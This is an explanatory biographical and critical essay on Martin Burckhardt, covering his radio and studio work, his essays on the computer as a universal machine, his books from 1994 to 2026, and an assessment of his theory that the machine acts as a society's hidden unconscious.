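# Martin Burckhardt: his career, his books and his theory of the machine

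## Who is Martin Burckhardt, and how did he come to write about computers?

Martin Burckhardt, born in Fulda in 1957, is a German author, audio artist and cultural theorist who lives in Berlin. He came to write about machines from literature and radio. Since the late 1980s he has written about them, especially the computer and its effects on work, thinking and the beliefs a society lives by. His name may come up in debates on artificial intelligence because he treats AI as a late episode in a history of machines that goes back to the Greeks, and looks to that history to explain why people attach religious hopes and fears to AI.

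Some English-speaking readers will have come across Burckhardt through *Ex nihilo*, a notice on LessWrong, an online forum known for its discussions of AI risk. It calls him "Dr. Martin Burckhardt", but the "Dr." has no support elsewhere. *Martin Burckhardt* (2003), a short biography by the Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe (ZKM), omits it, as does the author's note in *Above the Sea of Air. On Discomfort in Modernity* (2023), a page for one of his books by his publisher, Matthes & Seitz Berlin. These omissions are weak evidence, since many institutions print names without titles. But Hopkins Stanley, his English translator and collaborator, describes his early career in some detail in the introduction to Burckhardt's *In the Working Memory*, and mentions a master's thesis but no doctorate.

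According to ZKM, Burckhardt studied German, theatre studies and history in Cologne and has worked in Berlin as an author and audio artist since 1985. His master's thesis, which Stanley dates to the early 1980s, was about Walter Mehring, a Berlin satirist and cabaret poet, and Dadaism, the movement of artists who responded to the First World War with nonsense, collage and attacks on art itself. The detailed accounts of the rest of the 1980s come from Stanley and from Burckhardt himself, who has often told the story of his beginnings. ZKM gives only a few dates for this period, which are consistent with their accounts.

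### From the recording studio to the computer

The thesis led more or less directly to Burckhardt's first radio play, in which a group of Dadaists in an old people's home call for the death of modernity. Stanley describes the play but gives neither its title nor a broadcast date. Soon afterwards Burckhardt was working in the studio with Johannes Schmölling, who had just left the electronic music group Tangerine Dream to pursue his own projects. Burckhardt says he could not decide at the time whether he wanted to be the next Thomas Mann or a composer.

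Two of the machines in that studio mattered most for his later work. A sequencer stores a series of notes as instructions (which key, when, for how long) and sends them to a synthesizer at whatever tempo the user sets. Burckhardt found that it could play notes faster than any pianist, and he began to wonder why he had ever practised scales and Czerny's velocity studies. A sampler measures the sound signal from a microphone many thousands of times a second, stores the measurements as numbers, and plays the sound back from a keyboard, higher or lower depending on the key. Because it can use any noise, including the flushing toilet he likes to cite, Burckhardt concluded that the whole world had become a musical instrument.

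The question of what a sampler stores is stranger than the one the sequencer raised. A musician can play one recorded note at twelve pitches, backwards, or cut into pieces, and there is no more reason to say the machine stores one of these sounds than another. It stores a row of numbers from which all of them can be made. This is why a sampled sound struck Burckhardt as "a multiplicity". The idea was not wholly new, since composers had cut, reversed and sped up tape since the 1940s. But tape copies lose quality with each generation, and speeding up a tape also raises the pitch. Numbers can be copied without loss, and a program can in principle change one property of a sound while leaving the others alone. Burckhardt emphasized both points once he started to write theory.

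In the same years he made hour-long radio features, including programmes on Disneyworld, artificial intelligence and medieval cathedrals. Cathedrals later became one of the main examples in his history of the machine. His interest in AI led him to travel across the United States in the late 1980s to interview pioneers of the field, including Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early chatbot Eliza. Burckhardt says that what he heard pushed him further into cultural history, because he wanted to know why people give machines a metaphysical or even religious meaning. The underlying question was simply what a computer is. He called that question childlike in *Alien Logic*, a lecture he gave in Vienna in 2021.

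### The essays of 1988 to 1990

He first attempted an answer in "Digitale Metaphysik" ("Digital Metaphysics"), which the German cultural monthly *Merkur* published in April 1988. According to Stanley, Burckhardt began in this essay to trace how the computer might affect thinking, language, politics and people's understanding of themselves. In the notes, Stanley also traces several of Burckhardt's later motifs back to the essay, including alphabetic writing as an early form of code and the distinction between a genotype (the stored code) and a phenotype (any one thing the code produces).

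An editor commissioned the second essay, "Im Arbeitsspeicher", for a volume on the social philosophy of industrial labour. He wanted a text on the rationalisation of work, meaning its reorganisation for greater efficiency, and told Burckhardt that the professors he had asked before had all turned him down for lack of courage. The essay appeared in January 1990. "Arbeitsspeicher" is the ordinary German term for a computer's working memory, or RAM, but it literally means a store of work, and Burckhardt intends both meanings.

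Burckhardt starts from the observation that nobody seems to know quite what a computer is for. It can be a typewriter, a calculator, a pencil or a database, but none of these uses covers everything it can do. He therefore calls it a universal machine rather than a tool. He means that it has no single purpose and serves as a workshop for making other tools, including ones nobody has thought of yet. He compares it to money, which can be exchanged for any commodity, because a computer can become any tool that can be expressed in binary code.

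The phrase "universal machine" has an older technical sense. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a single machine that could carry out the computation of any other, given a description of that machine as input. Burckhardt uses the phrase more loosely. He is interested in the open workshop and hardly at all in what is computable, so he could later apply the term to the geared mechanisms of the Middle Ages, which computer scientists would not call universal.

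Burckhardt uses "digitalisation" for the conversion of sounds, images, texts and work processes into code that people can copy, alter and send anywhere. In later writings he also uses the word for the social order that results. Stanley distinguishes it from "digitising" by scale, using "digitise" for a file and "digitalise" for a library or an industry. Burckhardt's simplest example in the essay is the word processor. The letter on the screen is a description of a letter, the white area behind it is a description of a sheet of paper, and all that remains of the metal typewriter is a program, which is itself a text. He dislikes the word "simulation" for this because it suggests a sham. Code can also become a physical object again, as when a printer prints the page.

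#### The chicken without a chicken

The essay's longest example is a frozen dinner, "chicken, Indian". When a factory cooks chicken in giant vats, even good chicken loses its flavour, and the manufacturer has to put it back. In Burckhardt's account, the food chemist takes a real chicken dish as a template and uses a computerised spectrogram to break its flavour down into chemical compounds. This produces a characteristic pattern, a sort of fingerprint of the taste, which Burckhardt calls an olfactogram. The laboratory can then reproduce the flavour from the pattern without using any chicken, so the dinner would taste of chicken even if it contained none.

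So far the chemist is only imitating a flavour, and Burckhardt is more interested in the next step. Once the flavour exists as a list of values, the chemist can change one value, cross the pattern with that of another dish, or build a library of tastes and combine a little of one famous chef with a little of another. The chemist used to help preserve a dish that somebody else had cooked, but now he does the decisive work in production, choosing at his desk what the product will taste like. Burckhardt ends the passage by joking that such a creation needs a side dish with as little taste of its own as possible, and that the obvious candidate is chicken.

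He thus applies to matter what he had learned from the sampler. He writes that anything in code becomes a "genus", an ancestor that contains all its possible variations, of which the faithful copy is only one.

The chemistry is a little off, since Burckhardt speaks of acids and esters, and esters have more to do with the smell of fruit than of roast meat, but this doesn't harm the argument. A more serious difficulty is that flavour is harder to recover from code than sound. A loudspeaker turns any numbers into sound at once and at almost no cost. A list of compounds becomes a taste only after someone has bought or synthesised the compounds and mixed them, and some recipes will turn out to be unstable, poisonous or too expensive. Burckhardt does allow for this in a way, since he says that code contains the return to matter "at least as a possibility". But turning that possibility into a product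 is much harder for food than for music, and he passes over this rather quickly.

Burckhardt is more careful with his examples from engineering. An engineer who studies a simulated car crash can run the collision backwards with one keystroke and vary the properties of the metal one at a time, neither of which is possible in a real crash. But the engineer is now studying a program rather than nature, and the results are only as good as the assumptions that went into the program. Burckhardt calls this "digital solipsism".

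#### What happens to mental work

In the essay on work that the editor had asked for, Burckhardt argues that the real difference between mental and manual work is how easily a machine can take the worker's place. He rejects the usual definition of mental work as whatever is not done with the hands. A pianist playing a Chopin étude works with her hands, yet nobody counts her as a manual labourer. An assembly-line worker has low standing less because of the physical effort than because he has become part of the machinery. In Burckhardt's view, the computer is the first machine to take over mental as well as physical work, and as soon as it can do a piece of mental work, that work stops counting as mental.

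In the last part of the essay he applies this to the occupations of his day. Insurance clerks, refrigeration engineers and psychoanalysts were all considered mental workers in 1990, and he expected the computer to regroup them by how schematic their work really was. Knowledge learned by rote would lose its value. Employers would want imagination and abstract thinking, so the artist Joseph Beuys's saying that everyone is an artist would become something like a job requirement.

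There are two claims here. The first is that when a machine takes over a task, people think less of the task and pay less for it. This is an empirical claim, and there are good cases for it. For example, "computer" was once the name of an occupation, for people who did calculations by hand, and it has vanished. The second claim is about what mental work is, and it is nearly true by definition. Burckhardt writes that if an expert system (a program that applies a specialist's rules to new cases) can take over someone's work, this proves that the person was never an expert. That follows only if the program and the person do the work in the same way. A program may reach the same diagnosis as a doctor by a different method, and the doctor's method may still have required judgement. AI researchers complain about a version of this reasoning, which they call the "AI effect". As soon as a machine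 can do something, people decide that it never needed intelligence.

Burckhardt also made an exception for novelists and philosophers. He thought a novelist would be glad of a word processor but would write much the same novel, and a philosopher would hardly begin to think differently because of the computer. He then added that he was not sure. His doubt now seems more justified than the exception, because programs can write fluent prose on request.

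Burckhardt's remarks on storage show what the title literally means. Once a work process has been put into code, he argues, it no longer needs the worker. He compares a factory in which robots build robots to a library, or a museum of work, where the last supervisor has about as much to do as a museum attendant. His other example is a concert pianist whose keyboard movements have been stored on a computer. Anyone can then take over the performance, correct it or play about with it, and the individual's signature fades from the result. He saw the same loss of individual signature in large computer programs, which, like cathedrals, are the work of several generations. In a recent talk he describes a pianist who played a piece by Schumann in the studio and left, after which the grand piano, which had recorded the movements of the keys, played it again. He dates this to the early 1990s, which,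 if correct, means he had worked out the theory before he saw it happen.

*Merkur* published the third essay, "Die universale Maschine" ("The Universal Machine"), in December 1990. In "Im Arbeitsspeicher" Burckhardt had noted in passing that people argued about intelligent machines in a chiliastic tone, like believers awaiting a thousand-year kingdom. According to Stanley's notes, he took this up in the new essay and connected it with transhumanism, the hope of overcoming the limits of human life through technology. By then he was also publishing in the social science journal *Leviathan*, which printed two historical essays that he later turned into chapters of his first book (1994).

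### Teaching, a game and a podcast

While he was writing these essays, he also began to teach. In 1989 the radio editor Wolfgang Bauernfeind invited him to help run a three-week seminar at the Hochschule der Künste, Berlin's academy of arts. With Schmölling, they prepared young actors and sound engineers to work together on a production for broadcast. Burckhardt says that around 1992 Bauernfeind took half a dozen of the sound students to the public broadcaster to watch the professionals. The academy's studio was already fully digital, while the broadcaster's engineers, as Burckhardt knew from directing there, would not touch the multitrack machine. After a quarter of an hour, one of the students asked him in a whisper whether these people were serious. He concludes that people resist new tools because the tools upset their picture of themselves. The account is his own and reflects well on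 him, and the engineers might have told it differently.

The details of his other teaching are less clear. According to ZKM, he was teaching at "various universities and academies" by 2003, but it doesn't name them, and Matthes & Seitz Berlin simply calls him a lecturer. Neither biography mentions a permanent chair. He has made his career mainly outside the university, which may explain why his essays range so widely and cross disciplines so freely.

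In 2010 he founded the company Ludic Philosophy in Berlin, and in November 2011 it released TwinKomplex, a free-to-play browser game in German and English. New players take a test of their fitness for undercover work and then join the Decentral Intelligence Agency, a fictitious secret service based in Berlin. Each new agent works with three other players and has a week to solve a case, which may be a murder, a political crime or an ecological disaster, by going through documents, photographs, videos and recordings. Professional actors, including Irm Hermann, play the other characters in filmed scenes, and the game has no avatars or 3-D animation. Dirk Höfer, one of Burckhardt's co-writers on the game, later wrote a book with him on the digital world.

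Ten years later he spent two months at the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna. IWM's *Introducing our fellows arriving in May* (2021) lists him as a "Guest of the Institute" for May and June, with a project called "From the Social Engine". According to the project description in IWM's *Martin Burckhardt*, the pandemic prompted the project by showing how much daily life already depended on digitalisation, and the aim was to examine whether the machine can be read as a "social unconscious". He presented his answer to the institute in the lecture of 11 May.

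Most of what an English reader can find today comes from *Ex nihilo*, the bilingual newsletter and podcast that Burckhardt publishes on Substack. It carries essays, conversations with other authors, and translations of older texts, beginning with "Digitale Metaphysik" in December 2022. Stanley works on nearly all of the English material. For the audio version of one book chapter, Burckhardt's *Philosophy of the Machine 12*, Stanley is the speaker and co-translator. He and Burckhardt composed the music, and Burckhardt did the sound design, using skills from his earlier radio work.

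Burckhardt works on the translations with Stanley, so the English texts have the author's approval. In his introductions and notes, however, Stanley constantly reads the essays in light of Burckhardt's later work, and he traces a concept from thirty years later back to a sentence of 1990. The English version of "Die universale Maschine" even has a new title, "Emergence of the Psychotope", after Burckhardt's word for the shared unconscious that a universal machine creates in its epoch. Anyone who wants to know what Burckhardt thought in 1990 does better to read the essays before the notes. Burckhardt's *Ex nihilo* podcast was still running in the summer of 2026. Its guest on 2 June was the Viennese psychiatrist Raphael M. Bonelli, and the subject was the general confusion of the present.

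## What has he published, and how did the books turn to digitalisation?

Burckhardt had been writing about the computer for six years when his first book came out in 1994, but that book began in the Middle Ages. None of his books had "digital" in the title until 2014. He told an audience in Vienna in 2021 that once he had decided the computer was a universal machine, he had to find out whether there had ever been another. He found one in the wheelwork automaton, the medieval geared mechanism behind mills, moving figures and clocks.

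In *Über dem Luftmeer* (2023), the German original of *Above the Sea of Air*, he calls the universal machine a leitmotif of his thinking since his first book. The claim is fair, since he had already used the term as the title of an essay in December 1990. His later books covered a new period and reached new readers, but they pursued the same question.

### Two histories for Campus

The Frankfurt publisher Campus brought out *Metamorphosen von Raum und Zeit* ("Metamorphoses of Space and Time"), subtitled "A History of Perception", in 1994. According to Stanley's notes to the Vienna lecture, Burckhardt introduces the wheelwork automaton within the first few pages, as the engine of medieval society. A machine can change how people perceive the world. A mechanical clock, for example, divides the day into equal hours whatever the season, and people who live by it come to think of time as something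 they can count, save and charge for. In *Die Fremde in uns* (2026), Burckhardt still names the clock, money and central perspective together as the forms in which one machine changed Gothic Europe.

Campus published *Vom Geist der Maschine* ("On the Spirit of the Machine"), subtitled "A History of Cultural Upheavals", in 1999. One chapter is titled "Muttergottes Weltmaschine", roughly "Mother of God, World Machine". Burckhardt explained in Vienna that the idea came from the Gothic cathedrals, which were the most advanced technical projects of their time and which their builders dedicated to the Virgin Mary. This led him to study the dogma of the Immaculate Conception, the Catholic teaching that Mary was free of original sin from the moment she was conceived, and to ask what it might have to do with the machine. He says he met few like-minded people, because church historians and historians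 of technology both found the question blasphemous. Dotzler (2000) reviewed the book for the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* under the title *Gedankenflüge* ("Flights of Thought").

Stanley's notes follow the theme of the Virgin Mary and the machine through three of Burckhardt's books, from a 1994 chapter called "The Picture and the Mirror" to a 2018 chapter called "The Politics of Heaven".

### Smaller presses and a popular history

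After 1999 Burckhardt changed publishers often. König, an art book publisher in Cologne, brought out *Brandlhuber. Eine Fiktion* ("A Fiction") in 2005. The title is the surname of the architect Arno Brandlhuber.

The next book, *Die Scham der Philosophen* ("The Shame of the Philosophers", 2006), from the Berlin publisher Semele, matters more for his theory. It deals with the beginnings of Greek thought, and Stanley counts it among Burckhardt's four major works, with the two Campus books and *Philosophie der Maschine*. It contains the longer version of an argument that Burckhardt only sketched in Vienna, that the "Greek miracle" of the classical scholars was the arrival of a machine, the alphabet. His favourite example is the letter A, which descends from the Phoenician aleph, once a picture of a bull. He says he learned this at 35, in the car park of the State Library, from a book called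 *Sign and Design*, and was amazed that he had never learned it from Wittgenstein or modern linguistics. Judging by his age, this was in 1992 or 1993, more than ten years before *Die Scham der Philosophen* came out.

Semele also published *68. Die Geschichte einer Kulturrevolution*, on the student revolt of 1968, in 2007 or 2009 (bibliographies disagree). This book too features a machine, in a chapter titled "The Monster and its Telematic Guillotine", which *Ex nihilo* published in English in 2023 ("telematic" means acting at a distance through telecommunications). Burckhardt returns to the guillotine in *Über dem Luftmeer*, where he compares the hidden drive of a society to an unconscious without a head.

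Burckhardt wrote for general readers in his books with DuMont in Cologne. *Eine kleine Geschichte der großen Gedanken* ("A Little History of the Great Ideas", 2008) is a popular history of ideas that, according to its subtitle, tells how philosophy invented the world. In 2014 DuMont published *Wie die Philosophie unsere Welt erfand* ("How Philosophy Invented Our World"), which, judging by its title, looks like a new edition.

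### The digital present

By then Burckhardt had run a games company and released TwinKomplex, and his next books dealt explicitly with the networked world. Metrolit in Berlin published the first, *Digitale Renaissance. Manifest für eine neue Welt* ("Digital Renaissance. Manifesto for a New World"), in 2014. The e-book came out before the printed edition so that readers could comment on it, which suited his old view of code as something anyone can keep changing.

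He wrote *Alles und Nichts* ("All and Nothing", Matthes & Seitz Berlin, 2015) with Dirk Höfer, who had worked with him on the game. The book centres on a formula they derive from the English logician George Boole, x = xⁿ. Among whole numbers from zero up, it holds for every power n only if x is 0 or 1, the two digits computers use. Burckhardt reads the formula as a statement about copying, namely that whatever exists in code is already a population of itself. The German subtitle refers to a pandemonium of digital world destruction. Herder in Barcelona published a Spanish translation in 2017. Erik Butler's English translation, *All and Nothing: A Digital Apocalypse*, came out from MIT Press the same year and is the easiest of Burckhardt's books to find in English.

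His first novel, *Score*, appeared in 2015, the same year as the pandemonium. Knaus in Munich published it as a 351-page paperback, with simultaneous e-book and audio editions, as large publishers do with novels they expect to sell. The subtitle means "We are creating paradise on earth". Hans Hütt reviewed it in the Berlin daily *taz* on 21 July 2015, under the headline "Die Kälte des Erzählens" ("The Coldness of Storytelling"). The newspaper presented the book as a utopian novel about keeping terror in check.

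#### *Philosophie der Maschine*

Burckhardt returned to Matthes & Seitz for *Philosophie der Maschine* ("Philosophy of the Machine"), the most systematic statement of his theory. It came out in 2018, though some lists give 2017. The retailer Galaxus lists the release date as 9 January 2018, and Preisker and Raskin (2019), who reviewed the book together with *Machine* by Thomas Patrick Pringle, Gertrud Koch and Bernard Stiegler, also date it to 2018. Books released in early January are usually printed the year before, which may explain the 2017 date.

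The two Campus books were histories, while *Philosophie der Maschine* consists of short sections and starts from a riddle, the *deus ex machina*, the god whom a crane lowered onto the stage in Greek tragedy. According to the publisher's description, one thread of the book traces how European culture made God first a theatrical event, then a clockmaker and finally a programmer. This sequence illustrates a good part of the theory, since Burckhardt thinks that people model their highest being on the best machine they have.

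#### The history for Penguin

Ten months later, in November 2018, he told much of the same story to a far larger public in *Eine kurze Geschichte der Digitalisierung* ("A Short History of Digitalisation"), a small hardback from the German branch of Penguin with 256 pages and 107 colour pictures. Some online lists of his works leave it out. In the preface he complains that some people hail the machine as a heavenly Jerusalem and others damn it as an abyss, and that hardly anyone, programmers included, can say where the computer comes from. He had himself published a book for each camp in 2015.

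The table of contents shows how he sees the ancestry of the computer. The first two chapters are about electricity in the eighteenth century. Later subjects include Joseph-Marie Jacquard's automatic loom and the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a programmable calculator. The longest chapter, at 22 pages, is called "Alles und Nichts", like the book with Höfer. "War Games" is the last chapter before the middle of the book, and "the dwarfs of Silicon Valley" appear only on page 129. After that come "Amazing Grace, or How to Educate a Computer" (presumably about the programming pioneer Grace Hopper), the invention of the mouse, the ether and "the genius of the crowd". The epilogue is set in 2046, and it is unclear from its title whether the author dreamt it.

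In the first chapter, which is fairly typical of his method, Burckhardt claims that the internet began in 1746. That year the French abbé Jean-Antoine Nollet arranged six hundred monks in a circle about 600 metres across, joined them with iron wire and touched a Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. People at the time thought electricity was a fine fluid and expected it to run round the circle like a very fast wave. Instead, as far as anyone could see, all the monks twitched at once. Burckhardt connects this with Stephen Gray, a cloth dyer who had sent the same force along threads and wires in the 1720s and called them "lines of communication". He then discusses "real time", our name for delays too short to notice, and finally the processor, where transistors take the place of the monks.

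It is a very good story, and Burckhardt tells it well, but he is careless with the details. Most accounts have about two hundred monks. He places the transistors on a 1961 chip only 0.15 micrometres apart, a distance that manufacturers reached around 2000, and the time he gives for a signal to cross that distance is several thousand times too long. He does correctly calculate that a medieval angel flying the 978 kilometres from Barcelona to Milan in one second would travel at about a three-hundredth of the speed of light.

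A larger problem with the comparison is Burckhardt's claim that the monks and the transistors differ only in speed and size. A monk in Nollet's circle only passes the current on, whereas a transistor is a switch in which one signal controls whether another gets through, and this allows a row of transistors to calculate. Six hundred monks holding wires make a passable telegraph, so the line to the internet as a means of communication is defensible, but no number of monks connected this way would make a computer. The publisher goes further than Burckhardt and tells buyers that without Nollet nobody would be surfing the internet today. That is hard to believe, since William Watson was sending discharges across the Thames within about a year of Nollet's experiment.

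The looseness may be acceptable in a popular book, because the main point survives. Burckhardt wants readers to stop thinking of a computer as a tool they can have in hand like a hammer. He compares it to a cathedral that people have been building for centuries and now live inside. The book received some press attention. Horchert (2019) reviewed it in the foreign-policy journal *Internationale Politik*, alongside a book by a British-American critic of the internet.

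### The *Psychology of the Machine*

Since 2018 Burckhardt has again written for more patient readers. His current project at Matthes & Seitz is the *Psychologie der Maschine*, which Stanley describes as a series of five books. Two have appeared, in 2023 and 2026.

In *Psychology of the Machine*, a recorded conversation that he released a few days before the second volume, Burckhardt says that the series is meant to decipher a collective unconscious. Having examined in earlier books what machines did to institutions and ideas, he turns here to what they do to people's wishes, and argues against Sigmund Freud. The subtitle of the first volume, "Vom Unbehagen in der Moderne", adapts the title of Freud's *Civilization and Its Discontents*. Freud held that civilisation makes people unhappy by forcing them to give up ancient drives that never change. Burckhardt thinks that the drives have a history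 and that each new machine adds some. His example is the person who has cosmetic surgery to look like their own profile picture, a wish that no primal horde ever had.

*Über dem Luftmeer* takes its title from the old image of the atmosphere as a sea with human beings living at the bottom, and one of its main subjects is the discovery of the vacuum in the seventeenth century. According to the publisher's page for *Above the Sea of Air*, the book also covers Haitian voodoo, Babbage, *Frankenstein* and the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. It starts from the puzzle that philosophers have been announcing the end of modernity since the 1940s, yet modernity's technology develops faster than ever. Burckhardt says the only plausible explanation is that the stories people told about modernity were the wrong ones, because they left out the machine.

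A simpler explanation is that the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, whose "end of grand narratives" Burckhardt has in mind, was speaking of people's faith in progress. That faith can fade while computers get faster, so there is no contradiction to resolve. The book does not depend on the puzzle, however, and the question of where new desires come from is a good one either way.

#### Malinowski and the foreign land within

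The second volume, *Die Fremde in uns. Der blinde Fleck* ("The Foreign Land in Us. The Blind Spot"), turns to anthropology. Burckhardt had announced the idea in Vienna in 2021, when he asked what the present would look like to Bronisław Malinowski, the Polish anthropologist who lived among the Trobriand Islanders off New Guinea during the First World War. Malinowski found that even the most intelligent islanders could not describe the system of gift exchange they all took part in. He was able to describe it because he came from outside. Burckhardt wants to look at his own society as an outsider would, because he assumes its members understand their machines about as little as the islanders understood their gift exchange.

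The book is arranged as a before and after, which Burckhardt compares to the advertisements for hair restorer that delighted him as a child. The first half is about the world of magic. It starts with a psychological portrait of Malinowski and an account of his fieldwork, then compares magic with the machine in a chapter that runs from the Kwakiutl of north-western America to the hackers of Anonymous. After an interlude in which Burckhardt talks to a Martian, the second half contrasts the gift with interest on money and the taboo with the written sign, and ends in the present. The introduction breaks off for several pages so that an unnamed anthropologist, who talks about other people because he cannot stand himself, can speak, a device that seems to reflect Burckhardt's experience of writing radio plays.

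Two stories in the introduction illustrate his aim. In the first, the architect Filippo Brunelleschi, who worked out central perspective, plays a trick on a fat woodcarver in Florence. The man comes home to find somebody inside who claims to be him, everyone in the street calls him Matteo, and he goes to prison for Matteo's debts. In the end he agrees to be Matteo. Burckhardt takes this as an early demonstration that other people project an identity onto a person. In the second story, a student questions a chief of the Mpongwe in West Africa about his people's religious customs, using a list from the standard work on the subject. At one word the chief hesitates, goes into his house and comes back with a copy of the same book.

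The chief's book shows well how writing changes a culture that somebody has written down. Burckhardt then adds that "we" would say "the machine" instead of "writing", and many readers will stop at this point. If writing is a machine, his own book's division into a time before machines and a time after them depends on a definition. The Trobrianders, who built seagoing canoes, then count as living before machines only because they did not write. He is also still careless with facts, and calls the Portuguese prince Henry the Navigator a king.

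### Essays for Lettre International

Between books, Burckhardt tries out his ideas in Lettre International, a Berlin cultural quarterly that lists eighteen contributions by him. It published his essay on apocalyptic thinking in winter 2020 and *Blackbox Psychotope*, about his coinage "psychotope", in autumn 2024. *Blackbox Psychotope*, which *Ex nihilo* has since published in English, opens with Immanuel Kant's warning that inventing new words is childish.

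The two most recent essays are about money. "Geister, die man rief" (autumn 2025) takes its title from Goethe's sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot get rid of the spirits he has called up. According to its subtitle, it is a short history of capitalism without the Protestant ethic. The subtitle is aimed at the sociologist Max Weber, who traced the spirit of capitalism to the Protestants' belief in hard work. Lettre lists among the essay's subjects the twelfth-century abbot Bernard of Clairvaux, the sale of indulgences and the end in the 1970s of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Burckhardt had already made the medieval part of the argument in Vienna, where he said that interest on loans spread with the mechanical clock. The Church could not stop it and made room for usurers in purgatory, then sold remission of their punishment, and the Protestants rebelled against that trade.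 On this account capitalism helped to produce Protestantism. That order of events is a difficulty for the view that the Reformation started capitalism, which Weber did not hold. He knew about the medieval bankers and wanted to explain why people later came to regard making money as a duty.

"Nichts, vergoldet" ("Nothing, Gilded"), in the summer 2026 issue, applies the legend of King Midas, whose touch turned even his food to gold, to the attention economy, in which companies earn money from the time people spend looking at screens.

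## What does he argue about the machine, and does the argument hold?

Burckhardt's essays on money rest on a theory of the machine. He stated it most compactly in the Vienna lecture "Alien Logic", whose thesis is that the machine is the unconscious. He means this fairly literally.

### From the workshop to the unconscious

He starts from his old idea of the computer as a workshop for tools. In the Latin terms he borrows, a tool is a *forma formata*, a finished form, and the workshop is a *forma formans*, a form that produces other forms. The wheelwork automaton of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries was also a workshop, and it could drive mills, run clocks and play music.

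Burckhardt thinks the other novelties of the period then follow almost automatically. A geared mechanism breaks a movement into separate steps and repeats them at a fixed rate. If people organise work this way, they get the division of labour, and if they treat time this way, they get equal hours that a lender can charge for. No actual wheel has to be present, and in *Blackbox Psychotope* he counts the Florentine textile trade, which had more than twenty separate work steps in the thirteenth century, as a case of society copying the wheelwork.

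Yet histories of philosophy usually begin the mechanical age with René Descartes in the seventeenth century. Burckhardt finds this embarrassing, because either the medieval automaton had no thinker to make sense of it or Descartes came several centuries late. He concludes that medieval scholars lived with the machine and repressed it, and he speaks of "total amnesia".

Burckhardt then describes the machine as a social engine, a hidden drive that shapes a society's institutions and beliefs. His German word, *Gesellschaftstriebwerk*, contains both *Triebwerk*, an engine, and *Trieb*, Freud's word for a drive. People inside a society do not see its engine, just as Malinowski's islanders could not describe their own system of exchange. But they absorb its habits, such as punctuality, until these feel like part of their character. This process forms what Burckhardt calls the psychotope, a word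 he modelled on "biotope". Stanley, in *What does it mean to be literate?*, describes it as "an outsourced, historical unconscious". Burckhardt uses "alien logic" to mean patterns of thought that come from the machine and have no model in nature, such as money that grows by itself.

The amnesia is hard to square with the rest of the lecture, in which Burckhardt himself mentions two scholastics who noticed the machine and approved of it. One, whom he calls famous, turned God into a clockmaker, and the other told princes to think of their bodies as clockwork. The first is presumably Nicole Oresme, who in 1377 compared the heavens to a clock that somebody has made and left to run. Dante had already written approvingly of a striking clock in the *Paradiso* more than fifty years earlier.

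Burckhardt gives a better explanation for the delay in an older essay, *Die Wunschmaschinen sind tot. Es leben die Wunschmaschinen!* ("The Desiring Machines Are Dead. Long Live the Desiring Machines!"). There he also asks why Descartes came so late, and answers that a machine can serve as a metaphor only once people take it for granted. Descartes wrote that it is no less natural for a clock to tell the time than for a tree to bear fruit. A reader who accepts the comparison will start to believe that clocks have a nature, and then that the rules clockmakers built into them are laws of nature. Burckhardt calls this the whole magic trick of Cartesian philosophy. It is one of his best observations, and it explains the delay by time and habit alone, without any repression.

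It is also not quite clear what Burckhardt means by "machine". In Vienna he called it primarily an intellectual concept. An algorithm that recognises cats has no gears, and the Greeks spoke of a *mechané* before they applied the word to any object. He translates *mechané* as a deception of nature, though it usually means a contrivance or device. He could have supported his translation by citing the *Mechanical Problems*, a Greek treatise once attributed to Aristotle, which opens with useful effects that go against nature. Preisker and Raskin note that *Philosophie der Maschine* builds on this etymology throughout, and they found the result confusing. Burckhardt is looking for what comes before thought, but at times he seems to treat the machine and philosophy as equivalent.

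Their objection also applies to the lecture. A mill can shape the lives of people who never think about it, and the theory depends on this. But if the machine is a concept, someone must have thought of it first.

### The monk and the usurer

Burckhardt's fullest example is a scholastic monk who lives beside a cathedral. The monk admires the clock and the moving figures, which seem to him to prove the greatness of God. He also meets people who lend at interest, and they horrify him. Aristotle had taught that a coin is sterile, so money that produces more money is unnatural. The monk may have heard Caesarius of Heisterbach's story about a dead usurer, Jutta of Frechen. In Burckhardt's version, her corpse lies still while a monk prays to save her from purgatory, but its hands begin to count money when he stops.

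The monk praises the clock and wants to see interest burn in hell, without suspecting that the two are connected. Burckhardt sees both as products of one machine, since the clock cuts time into equal units and the lender charges for them.

The Church gave in by making room for usurers in purgatory, which Burckhardt calls a mezzanine between heaven and hell. Because a term there could be shortened, the Church could sell indulgences. He compares them to cheques payable in heaven and says they carried a papal guarantee and a serial number. A believer who bought one for a dead relative was keeping accounts with God. In fighting the new economy, the clergy had unintentionally brought its bookkeeping into religion. Burckhardt sees this as an effect of the psychotope, which even its opponents end up serving.

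The Jutta story does not quite fit. In the passage from Caesarius quoted in the lecture's notes, a devil moves the dead woman's arms and a man called Gerlac drives it out, with no mention of purgatory. Caesarius tells a more suitable story elsewhere in the same book, about a usurer from Liège whose widow frees him from purgatory by years of prayer. The religious half of Burckhardt's example has good support from the French historian Jacques Le Goff, who gave the Liège story great weight. He argued, much as Burckhardt does, that purgatory gave usurers some hope of heaven and so made the beginnings of capitalism easier.

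The mechanical clock came too late for this argument. Le Goff dated the noun *purgatorium* to the 1170s or 1180s, and Caesarius was writing around 1220, but the first mechanical clocks in Europe appeared only towards the end of the thirteenth century. Well before then, churchmen were complaining that the usurer sells time, which belongs to God, so people did not need the clock to connect time with money.

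If Burckhardt's machine is the clock, it comes too late to explain purgatory. He could reply that he means wheelwork in general, and that mills are older than clocks, but the Romans already had geared water mills, which is more than a thousand years too early. Charging interest is also ancient, since Aristotle condemned it and Greeks were presumably already doing it.

Cause and effect may even run the other way. In *Die Fremde in uns*, Burckhardt relies on the economic historian David Landes for a comparison between Europe and China. In his history of clocks, Landes argued that the clock was invented because some people, above all monks with fixed hours of prayer, already wanted to measure time. The clock still had important effects, since a public clock in a tower allowed a whole town to work and pay by the hour. But on this account, it amplified habits that some people already had.

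Burckhardt also relies on Lynn White, the American historian of technology, for the idea of an industrial revolution in the Middle Ages. Eleanora Carus-Wilson had used the phrase in 1941, before White's main work on the subject, for the spread of water-driven fulling mills, which pounded woollen cloth, in thirteenth-century England. Relying on White is also risky. His best-known argument was that the stirrup gave rise to feudalism, and in 1963 the historians Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton attacked it as technical determinism. Burckhardt has to answer the same charge.

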